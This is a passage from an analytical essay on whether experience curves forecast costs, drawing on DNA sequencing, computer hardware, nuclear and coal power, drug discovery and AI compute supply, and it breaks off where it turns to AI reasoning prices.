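DNA sequencing has been included only in the test of the time trend, so it doesn't count as a success for experience curves the way solar power does. Lafond and colleagues started from nearly the same list of technologies when they tested Wright's law, but they removed DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it. Nobody can calculate a learning rate without knowing how much people have sequenced.

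Wetterstrand and LoTempio have since published the cumulative output of the NHGRI-funded centres. By a rough calculation from their data, the cost per million bases fell by about 40% with each doubling of cumulative output before the break, 58% during the fast years and 40% afterwards. The experience curve looks fairly stable, and it is more stable than the yearly rates.

It is weak evidence of learning, though, because the falling price may have driven production rather than the reverse. If a funder spends the same amount every year, its yearly output doubles each time the price halves, and its cumulative output soon does too. The data then show a learning rate of 50%, whatever made the price fall. NHGRI's case is close to this. Its sequencing budget fell from a peak of $199.3 million in 2002 to $60 million by 2020, while its centres' cumulative output grew several hundred thousandfold.

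The data also omit sequencing done elsewhere and everything the centres did before 2001. The relevant experience may also have been the machine manufacturers' rather than the centres'. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand credit the centres with real savings from scale and better sample preparation, but they attribute most of the fall in cost, especially since about 2007, to better machines. An experience curve for the machines would require data on the manufacturers' output.

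### What became scarce instead

NHGRI's cost figures exclude most of what happens after a machine has read the DNA. They cover initial data processing, but not assembling the genome, finding the variants in it or interpreting them. They also leave out computing equipment. So the cost of making sense of a genome could have risen, fallen or stayed the same without changing the curve at all. By 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis had published a commentary under the title *The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?*

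Computing costs rose relative to sequencing costs because sequencing became cheaper much faster than computing did. Suppose that each base always needs the same amount of computation and that the price of computing halves every two years. Between October 2007 and October 2011, computing would have become 4 times cheaper, while sequencing a base became about 4,600 times cheaper. Processing that cost a tenth of a cent per dollar of sequencing in 2007 would have cost about $1.15 per dollar of sequencing four years later. On the same assumptions, the trend has reversed since 2015, because sequencing prices have fallen more slowly than computing prices.

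That would make computing a larger part of the bill, but it doesn't make genomics compute-limited. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect the difficulty of combining data from many institutions to hold back studies of common diseases. The difficulty is partly technical, but researchers must also make sure that each use of the data is consistent with what the participants agreed to. This is the judgement of two experienced NHGRI officials, not a measurement of what more computing would achieve, but buying processors would not solve the consent problem.

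Interpretation has been a harder limit for some questions than for others. Mendelian diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, come from variants with very strong effects. These variants almost always appear in affected people and almost never in their unaffected relatives, so researchers can find the cause by comparing a small number of people. Cheap sequencing made this approach highly successful. Common diseases such as type 2 diabetes can involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Most of the variants have weak effects, and the great majority lie outside protein-coding regions. Studies have linked more than 70,000 variants to human traits, but it is much harder to establish which variants are responsible and which genes they act on. Green (2026), a former director of NHGRI, writes that the specific genomic contributions to most common diseases are still poorly understood.

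A crude count of publications also suggests that price soon stopped being the main constraint. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand found 1,040 new publications with "whole genome sequencing" in the title or abstract in 2005, and 25,400 in 2018. The count grew 24-fold while the cost of a genome fell about 10,000-fold. The later papers often used far more data, so the count understates the growth in research, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

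### What a forecaster could have known in 2005

Someone who extrapolated the trend between September 2001 and October 2005 would have predicted a $1,000 genome in late 2025. NHGRI's figure first fell below $1,000 in February 2019. An error of about seven years is tolerable for a twenty-year forecast, but the cost predictions for the years in between were much further off. The same trend gives $122,000 for October 2015, when the actual cost was $1,245.

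Better information was available outside the price data. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NHGRI, invited proposals for cheaper sequencing methods. The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* reported that sequencing a mammalian genome then cost $10 million to $50 million and that NIH hoped to cut this by a factor of 10,000 in ten years. Schloss (2026), who directed NHGRI's technology development programme, describes the plan in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* as a hundredfold reduction in five years and another hundredfold in the next five. The grants supported approaches ranging from smaller, more automated versions of the existing method to nanopores, tiny holes through which a strand of DNA passes as a device reads it.

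These targets were much better forecasts than the trend. NHGRI reported in 2010 that the programme had passed its first goal, a $100,000 genome, the year before. The trend from 2005 implied about $2 million for October 2009. In October 2014, ten years after the programme began, a genome cost $5,731, nearly six times the $1,000 target but about a thirty-fourth of what the trend implied. Sequencing is famous partly because its targets were nearly met, so this case doesn't show that forecasters should believe funders' targets in general. But a forecaster who knew that several groups were working on entirely different methods had good reason to make the error bars much wider on the side of cheaper sequencing.

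The curve would have been even less help in predicting what researchers would do with cheap genomes. Many of the questions the field took up had not motivated the Human Genome Project, and some emerged only once there was enough data to reveal unexpected features of the genome. Cheaper data also made some questions harder to answer. In 2004, researchers could detect large rearrangements of DNA with the older methods, though at prohibitive cost. The cheaper machines produced short reads that could not fully reveal the larger rearrangements.

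Researchers began large studies of genetic variation before they could afford to sequence every genome in full. The HapMap project, which published its map of human genetic variation in 2005, sampled more than 250 people, and sequencing all their genomes in full might have cost over $2.5 billion. The project instead sequenced selected regions to find common variants, then tested for those variants in more people. The 1000 Genomes Project, which began in 2008, also saved money by reading whole genomes fewer times and by sequencing only the protein-coding regions. In 2019, years after the project published its main results, researchers sequenced its samples again, this time in full, at a cost of about $3 million for 2,000 genomes.

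## Computer hardware: a steady curve and the fields that depended on it

Computer hardware has been getting cheaper for longer than DNA sequencing has, and much more steadily. AI runs on this hardware, so any forecast of what AI research will cost depends partly on future chip prices. Several fields relied on ever cheaper computing decades before language models existed, and their history is the best evidence of what happens to a field when its results depend on compute.

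### The measured curves

The dataset Lafond and colleagues used for their hindcasts includes three hardware products: transistors (the switches that make up a chip), DRAM (a computer's working memory) and hard disks. The natural logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.498 a year for transistors, 0.446 for DRAM and 0.593 for hard disks. The table converts these figures to percentages and adds solar modules for comparison. Its last two columns give the standard deviation of the yearly noise around each rule.

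| Product | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | Learning rate | Noise, time trend | Noise, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 44% | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 38% | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 45% | 47% | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Solar modules | 41 | 11% | 23% | 0.153 | 0.145 |

Over the whole record, the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of about 100 million. On a logarithmic scale, it fell about four times as fast as the cost of solar modules. Roughly half of that difference comes from a higher learning rate and the rest from faster growth in cumulative production, which doubled every 14 months for transistors.

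The hardware curves are noisier than solar's, but their trends are so steep that the noise matters less. Under the error formula used for solar modules, one standard deviation for a ten-year transistor forecast is a factor of about 2.6. The forecast is that transistors will become 140 times cheaper, so even if progress fell two standard deviations short, they would still become more than 20 times cheaper.

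### Where the trends slowed

The sources for these hardware records were published in 2009 or earlier, and all three trends slowed soon afterwards. For transistors, the slowdown came around the 28-nanometre generation of chips, which entered production in about 2011. Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, but the extra processing steps used up much of the saving. DRAM prices also fell more slowly in the 2010s than in earlier decades. The trend changed most sharply for hard disks. Floods in Thailand closed factories in late 2011 and pushed prices up, and when prices started falling again, they fell much more slowly than before.

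A forecast based on the hard disk trend would have been badly wrong. On that trend, disk space that cost $80 in 2010 would have cost about 20 cents in 2020. The error formula puts the upper end of the range, at two standard deviations, at about $4. The real price was roughly $20. The error bars were far too narrow, as they were for sequencing, because the record covered only 19 years, all from the period of fast progress.

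### What kept the curve straight

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, as Moore had predicted. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Because chip density grew at a nearly constant rate, each researcher's productivity must have fallen by about the same factor as the number of researchers rose.

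The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, says research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers needed to maintain the same pace of improvement doubles every ten years. If the industry had kept the same number of researchers as in the early 1970s, the most recent doubling of chip density would have taken about 36 years instead of two, assuming that half as many researchers take twice as long.

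A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* did not find this surprising. The commentator pointed out that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was in 1970, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did. If productivity means density added per researcher, it has risen more than a millionfold. The commentator complained that economists expect exponential growth by default because it is easy to write down.

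That is a fair objection to calling today's researchers unproductive, but it matters little for forecasting. On either measure, the density curve stayed straight because chipmakers kept hiring more researchers, and a forecaster who looked only at the curve would not have known that research effort was growing 18-fold. Beyond chips, Bloom and colleagues report rising research effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) extended the finding beyond the United States.

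So a smooth curve can depend on investment that somebody has to keep increasing. It may look like a law of nature for 40 years and then bend when the next increase costs more than the industry expects to earn from it, and nobody could predict the bend from the price data alone.

### Time, production or investment?

We can't tell from the hardware record whether research effort, cumulative production or the passage of time explains the fall in cost, because all three rose steadily together and each fits the data. Wright's law leaves slightly less unexplained variation than the time trend for transistors and DRAM, while the time trend leaves less for hard disks.

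Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues summarise several of these studies, and the results conflict. Alberth (2008) found that experience curves forecast far better than a time trend. Funk and Magee (2015) found that some technologies improved a great deal while hardly anyone was producing them. Magee and colleagues (2016) measured experience by yearly patents, and found that costs kept falling exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially. Sinclair and colleagues (2000) proposed that production is connected to investment because a firm that has produced a lot expects to sell a lot, which gives it a reason to pay for research that lowers its costs.

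The transistor data are consistent with Sinclair's account. Output grew by about 80% a year while cost fell by 39%, so if prices tracked costs, sales rose by about 9% a year. The fall in research productivity implies that research effort grew by about 7% a year. Firms that spent a steady share of their sales on research would produce roughly this pattern. The comparison is loose because Bloom and colleagues adjust research spending for wages. The match may also be a coincidence.

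A high learning rate can be weak evidence that experience lowers prices. Hard disks have a measured rate of 47%, but their output grew almost exactly as fast as their price fell, so total spending was roughly flat. As with sequencing, flat spending alone could account for the measured rate.

For AI, a forecaster should therefore ask what exponential growth lies behind the price curve and whether it can continue. Research spending, chip production and the number of users have all grown quickly, and a slowdown in any of them might make prices fall more slowly.

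### Fields that ran on cheap computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied five areas in which better results depended on computers: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape) and oil exploration. Most earlier studies had measured computing by what organisations spent on it. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power itself and estimated that it explained 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the area.

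They also found that steady improvement required exponential growth in compute. In symbols:

performance = a + b × log(compute)

Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance, however many doublings came before. In chess, this is because a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need about 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. Pruning reduces that number, but each extra move still multiplies the work. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid. Halving the horizontal spacing quadruples the number of cells and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about eightfold.

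Any single addition of compute therefore had a tiny effect, but compute mattered because the amount used grew so much every year. Since 1990, the computing power used in the five areas has grown by between 38% and 145% a year. Over a decade, the lower rate produces a 25-fold increase and the higher rate about a 7,800-fold one.

Nobody could have paid for this at constant prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of compute adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. A gain of 500 points takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much compute. If the price of compute falls by 39% a year, a team with a fixed budget can make that gain in about 14 years. If the price falls by only 10% a year, it takes about 66 years. The exponential fall in hardware cost produced steady progress in the field, and a slower fall means slower progress unless budgets grow.

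The study shows that large increases in compute drove progress, but it does not quite show that these fields were compute-limited in the sense used here. An input's share of past improvement depends on how much it grew as well as on how strongly the field responded to it. If 1% more researchers improves a field's results five times as much as 1% more compute, but compute grows by 60% a year and the number of researchers by 3%, compute still accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, even though the field is limited by people. Thompson and colleagues also count the algorithm changes needed to use more compute as part of compute's contribution, although people had to invent them.

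### What these fields have in common

In all five areas, people could tell whether a result was better. Chess and Go programs earn ratings by playing each other, forecasters compare their forecasts with the weather that follows, biologists compare predicted protein shapes with laboratory measurements, and oil companies learn whether they were right when they drill. Most of these checks take little effort compared with producing the result. Drilling and laboratory work are expensive, but one well can test the results of a great deal of computation.

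They also had a known method for turning computation into better results. Go programs lacked one for decades, and faster computers helped them much less than they helped chess programs, because nobody had a good way to score an unfinished Go position and there were too many moves to search exhaustively. In 2006, researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it and concentrates on the moves that do well. More computation then meant more simulated games and stronger play. Before that, Go was limited by ideas, and a forecaster with a perfect curve for chip prices could not have predicted when the right idea would arrive.

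Protein folding changed in a different way. The field relies heavily on computing, but its largest single advance also depended on data collected by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which made that advance in 2020, learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. It needed plenty of compute, but no amount of compute could have replaced that archive.

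All five areas had a fixed goal, such as winning more games or reducing forecast errors, but most research fields don't have one. Their members argue about which questions matter, and often can't score an answer soon after someone proposes it. Compute can therefore improve performance on a fixed task more easily than it can improve the output of a whole discipline.

### How fast the supply of AI compute is growing

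The compute available for AI is now growing faster than it did in most of those fields. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

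Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that any slowdown could reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. These figures describe new capacity. An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that the total capacity in use had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

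Operations per second are an imperfect measure of how much work chips can do. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of it could run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. When a model writes text, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Faster memory can therefore raise useful output by more than the increase in operations per second. As a result, the same chips would give a steeper cost curve per agent-hour than per operation.

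Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also identify high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM, as the bottleneck in how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They calculate from projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 that the resulting hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents based on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures estimate capacity, and Li and Bye stress that the quality of the agents' work varies.

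### How compute can be scarce while it gets cheaper

Compute can be scarce even though its supply more than doubles every year, because demand can grow faster. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, also describes demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply.

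Part of the explanation is that "cheaper" can refer to a task or to a machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that renting a chip costs $2 an hour and an agent needs one hour to analyse a dataset. A year later, better models and software let the same chip analyse five datasets an hour, but the rent has risen to $3 because many more people want to use the chip. Each analysis now costs 60 cents, 70% less than before. A laboratory that used to analyse ten datasets a month may now want to analyse a thousand, which would raise its monthly compute bill from $20 to $600.

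Better models lower prices, but they also increase demand. When an agent first becomes able to do a week's work reliably, people who had no use for it before start competing for the same chips. The price of a given task can therefore keep falling quickly, as AI inference prices have, while the wait for chips gets longer.

Access to compute also depends on where the chips go. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A university department elsewhere could be short of compute even in a year when global supply more than doubled. AI laboratories and large companies can also usually outbid academic researchers for the compute that is available.

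The shortage may not last. Li and Bye estimate that if 20% of the compute in their projection served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, there could be more agents than work for them, or prices would have to fall steeply.

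A field could still be compute-limited even during a glut. In the formula that fits chess and weather forecasting, 10% more compute adds the same amount to performance whether the field has one computer or a million. When cheaper chips let forecasters use a finer grid, they still want an even finer one.

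## Nuclear power, drug discovery and other curves that failed

American nuclear reactors got more expensive as the country built more of them, whereas solar modules, chips and sequencing all got cheaper as the world made more of them, even when the pace was hard to predict. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, fitted an experience curve to 107 US plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, which means that each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity multiplied the cost of a kilowatt of new capacity by about 2.15. An international guideline for estimating the cost of new reactor types assumes that costs fall by 6% per doubling. Over three doublings, that rate would cut costs by 17%, while the estimated US rate would multiply them by about ten.

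Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated learning rates for seven countries and found that nuclear costs fell rapidly with experience at first, then began to rise rapidly in the late 1960s and the 1970s. A forecaster who extended the curve in 1967 would have wrongly predicted that costs would keep falling.

Some of that early fall may not have come from learning. The first American reactors were small demonstration plants. Utilities ordered the next group between 1964 and 1967 under "turnkey" contracts, in which the manufacturer promised a finished plant at an agreed price. A manufacturer that wants to open up a market may sell below cost, as Chinese solar module makers did in their price war.

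### France, South Korea and China

France had the best conditions for learning. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered 58 reactors of a few standard types, and regulation was stable. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that construction costs still rose substantially, and called this "negative learning". Grubler's earlier report, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), put the cost per kilowatt, in 1998 francs, at about 4,000 to 4,200 for the first reactors and about 13,800 to 14,700 for the last four, roughly 3.5 times as much. The average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126.

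Grubler mainly blames changes in design. EDF moved to larger reactors to save money, but more complicated building sites and longer construction times cancelled the savings. French manufacturers and the atomic energy agency then replaced a proven American design with an increasingly French one, and the last four reactors used an entirely new design to which little earlier experience applied. Grubler thinks safety improvements had only a small effect on cost.

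EDF's engineers forecast the rise in costs fairly well. In 1978 they projected a cost of about 7,800 francs per kilowatt for 1985, and Grubler estimates that it was actually 7,833. A curve based on costs falling with learning would have been much less accurate, whereas for solar power, cost curves were more accurate than experts. The engineers' later projections missed the cost overruns of the final reactor design.

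Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures from a later official audit and found a smaller rise. They also found that costs fell when France repeated the same size and type of reactor. In the United States, however, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within all four standard designs that utilities had built in large numbers. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

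Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) made the widest comparison, collecting costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Their strongest example was South Korea, where costs fell continuously. According to a summary of the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of them worked, South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors, and a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants.

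Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that costs had risen in almost every country since the 1970s, and that the South Korean figures came from the utility, without an independent audit. They also said that the French audit had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. An omission spread evenly over all the reactors would make French costs look lower without changing the trend, but the audit also reported costs for pairs of reactors, which hides some of the variation.

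The two groups also disagreed about interest. Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, as if the plant were built in one night. Excluding interest matters most for slow projects. If a builder spends evenly over the construction period and borrows at 7% a year, interest adds about 21% to the cost of a plant that takes 63 months and 48% to one that takes 126. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that financing conditions differ so much between countries and decades that including interest would hide any trend in construction itself. Overnight costs seem the better measure of whether builders learn, though a utility deciding whether to buy a reactor needs to include the interest.

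Both groups agree that nuclear power has no single learning rate that applies everywhere, which rules out a global curve like the one that works for solar modules.

China is a more recent exception to the rising trend. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. They attribute most of the fall to replacing imported parts with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much. China built most of its 58 operating reactors while costs were stable, so its learning rate over that period was close to zero. Some learning may still have taken place, offsetting the cost of safety features added after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

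### Which costs rose in the United States

To find out why American reactors became more expensive, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, on-site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72% of the increase. Most of these have little to do with the reactor's hardware. A 1988 government cost database listed likely reasons for the increase, including new safety rules, design changes during construction, rigid quality checks and low morale.

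Workers also installed about 40% less steel and about 50% less concrete per hour in 1987 than in 1976. In interviews, craft workers reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools or materials, working in overcrowded areas or held up by another crew. A crew can't easily learn by repetition in these conditions.

A sensible redesign can raise costs, as happened with the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. In Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor, air flows between a steel vessel and a concrete outer wall to cool the reactor without pumps. The two layers used to support each other, but now each must stand alone, and the steel is five times as thick. The thicker steel was the largest cause of the building's cost increase between 1987 and 2017.

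Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay by a co-author of the 349-reactor study, argues that costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. Reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, but point out that 40% of US cancellations came before it. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in containment costs to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on site. That probably underestimates the total effect of safety rules, because the rules also influenced the designs. It also covers only the containment building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the plant's cost.

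### The price of fuel and the cost of coal power

Coal power followed a good cost curve for most of a century. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006 as a sum:

cost of electricity = fuel + construction + operation and maintenance

The fuel term is the delivered price of coal divided by the energy it contains and by the plant's efficiency. The construction term spreads the cost of the plant over the electricity it generates. Total cost fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose 57% by 2006.

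More than half of the fall came from efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By about 1960 the average had reached around 33%, where it has stayed. Another tenfold gain is physically impossible, and raising the average to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%.

That left the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its history from a random walk, in which each year's change is independent of the last. They argue that we should expect this of a commodity. If traders could easily predict that coal would be cheaper in ten years, they would act on the prediction and remove the pattern. Better designs can reduce how much coal a plant burns, but they can't make the price of coal follow a learning curve.

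If one part of a technology's cost doesn't fall, the curve for its total cost flattens gradually, which is easy to miss. Suppose that fuel is 45% of the cost of electricity, construction 45% and maintenance 10%, and that only construction gets cheaper, by 20% per doubling. The first doubling cuts the total by 9%, the fifth by 5% and the tenth by 2%. The total can never fall below 55% of its starting value.

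Modellers also assumed floors for the cost of solar power, but the actual cost fell below them. The floor for coal power is better founded because it comes from the price of coal, which has a long record. That floor changes with the price of coal, though, and between 1968 and 1978 those price changes alone raised the cost of generation by 64%.

The construction costs of coal plants also reversed. They fell until 1970 and then roughly doubled by 1987, partly because new laws required plants to install equipment to clean their exhaust gases. McNerney and colleagues compare this with the Model T Ford, whose price followed Wright's law well until Ford stopped making it. Ford's next cars were better and cost more. An experience curve describes a product with fixed requirements, and cleaner coal plants were in effect a new product.

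### Drug discovery

Drug discovery is closer to AI-assisted research because its product is a research result. It had many of the advantages that people now expect from AI. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell describes how sequencing, chemical screening, computer-aided design and other tools spread through the industry or became orders of magnitude cheaper between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold.

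In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues reported that drug approvals per billion dollars of R&D spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950 (quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They named this trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 the average new drug cost $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures, according to the blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

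The reading notes *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021) list three of the paper's explanations. First, new drugs have to improve on old ones. Good treatments for stomach ulcers, for example, stay on the market, usually as cheap generics, so a company gains little by inventing another that is no better. Second, regulators have become stricter. Third, researchers have shifted towards testing huge numbers of compounds against a single molecular target, usually a protein they believe is involved in a disease. This screening is fast, but it finds useful drugs only if the target matters as much as they think, and they still understand many diseases poorly.

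Screening can get much cheaper without making drugs cheaper, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that finding a candidate drug costs $20 million, testing it in people costs $100 million, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1.2 billion. If finding candidates becomes a hundred times cheaper, the cost per approved drug falls only to about $1.0 billion. If the cheaper method also yields slightly worse candidates, so that one in twelve succeeds, the cost goes back up to about $1.2 billion. Doubling the original success rate would cut the cost to $600 million, even if screening got no cheaper.

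Scannell and colleagues also proposed that companies had spent too freely, adding staff and projects because earlier research had paid well. If so, the cost per drug partly measures what companies were willing to spend and overstates how much harder discovery became. Counting approvals also gives a cure for a common disease the same weight as a minor improvement on an existing drug.

The decline stopped around the time the paper came out. The US Food and Drug Administration approved fewer than 25 new drugs a year on average in the 2000s, and about 50 a year between 2017 and 2024. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that approvals per dollar had risen since 2010, and attributed much of the rise to better information about which targets and patients to choose, including evidence from human genetics. Cheap sequencing may therefore have eventually helped by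 improving those choices, but only decades after the tools began to get cheaper. A forecaster who used the price of sequencing or computing to predict the cost of drugs would have been wrong about the direction for most of that time.

### Nordhaus's critique of learning rates

Even a curve that fits well can mislead about why costs fell. The economist William Nordhaus (not Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the reactor study) argued that standard estimates of learning rates are too high because they attribute progress from other sources to production.

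Suppose that outside progress, such as better materials from another industry, lowers a product's cost by h a year. Learning lowers it by a further b for each unit of growth in cumulative production, r. Demand grows by w a year by itself, and also responds to lower prices with elasticity ε. With all changes in logarithms and steady growth, this gives two equations:

yearly fall in cost = h + b × r

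r = w + ε × yearly fall in cost

The slope that a forecaster measures is the yearly fall in cost divided by r. Solving the two equations gives

measured slope = (h + b × w) / (w + ε × h)

If there is no learning (b = 0), h and w are both 0.05, and ε is 1, the measured slope is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, which looks like a learning rate of 29%. A government that relied on that rate and paid to double production would expect costs to fall by 29%, but the extra production would not lower them at all. With a true learning rate of 13% (b = 0.2) and the other values unchanged, the measured rate would be 34%.

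Lafond and colleagues mention this problem but set it aside, which doesn't harm their forecasts as long as outside progress and demand keep growing at the same rates.

Some evidence also suggests that experience causes part of the fall in costs. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied US military production in the Second World War, when the government bought weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend. If this result applies to other products, experience does lower costs, but by less than measured learning rates imply.

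### Design complexity

*Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation of why some products improve slowly. In its model, a product consists of components, and changing one component forces engineers to change others that depend on it. Each attempt at improvement randomly assigns new costs to all the affected components, and the engineers keep the change only if the total cost falls.

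Suppose that every component has reached one-tenth of its starting cost. If a new version is equally likely to cost anything between zero and the starting cost, an engineer who can change one component alone has a 1 in 10 chance of improving it. If three components have to change together, the chance that all three get cheaper is only 1 in 1,000. Some combinations with one dearer part would also lower the total, but the odds still worsen rapidly as costs fall. When d components have to change together, the model gives

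cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/d)

If engineers make attempts in proportion to production, this is Wright's law. The table uses the simplest version of the model, in which each component is equally easy to improve.

| Components that change together | Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings, relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 3% |
| 5 | 13% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 50% |

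The containment building of the AP1000 reactor is an example of linked components, because a change to the cooling system altered the thickness of the steel and the work needed to install it. But the model can't explain why nuclear costs rose, since its engineers reject every change that makes the product more expensive. Real engineers sometimes have to accept such changes to meet new requirements. Unlike the model's engineers, who try changes at random, they can also redesign a product so that fewer parts depend on each other, which should raise its learning rate.

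### Which technologies get plotted

Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent successful technologies, so typical learning rates from such databases are probably too high for a new technology picked at random.

Forecasters may mostly use cost curves for products that already have a clear downward trend, like those in the databases, and this is a good defence of the curves for solar modules. But a forecaster in the middle of a record doesn't know whether the trend will last. In 1967 nuclear power would have looked like a technology with a clear downward trend. Farmer and Lafond considered 66 technologies and left out the 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, but they needed the full records to identify those 13.

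Even a few such reversals would make the published error ranges too narrow. If one in ten technologies with a good record later reverses and ends up outside its range, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain only about 86%.

### When to trust a cost curve

These failures suggest some checks to make before extending a curve:

- The product should have to meet the same standard at the end of the forecast as at the start. If buyers or regulators are likely to ask for more, the old curve describes a different product.
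- The price should cover the seller's costs. Otherwise a fall in price may only show how much money the seller is willing to lose.
- No purchased input with a trendless price should make up a large part of the cost. If one does, it needs a separate forecast.
- Producers should make the product many times under similar conditions, preferably in factories, and be able to improve one part without redesigning the rest.
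- Whatever has grown along with the fall in cost, such as production or research spending, should be able to keep growing for the whole forecast.
- The record should be long compared with the forecast, and no group should be close to replacing the current method, as several were in DNA sequencing in 2005.
- The curve should measure the cost of the result that people want. In drug discovery that means the cost of an approved drug, including the failures, and not the cost of screening a compound.

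## The price of AI reasoning: is it an experience curve?

AI reasoning has been getting cheaper faster than solar modules, chips or DNA sequencing did over their whole records, but its record is much shorter. OpenAI fully opened GPT-3 to paying customers only in November 2021, and good price data start in 2023. Sellers may also be charging less than their costs. Both problems are reasons to distrust the cost curve for AI reasoning, but any date for cost parity in research has to rest on it.

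The fixed-performance price is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score or completes a given task. It has fallen steeply, while the frontier price, the cost of running the best available model, has risen.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

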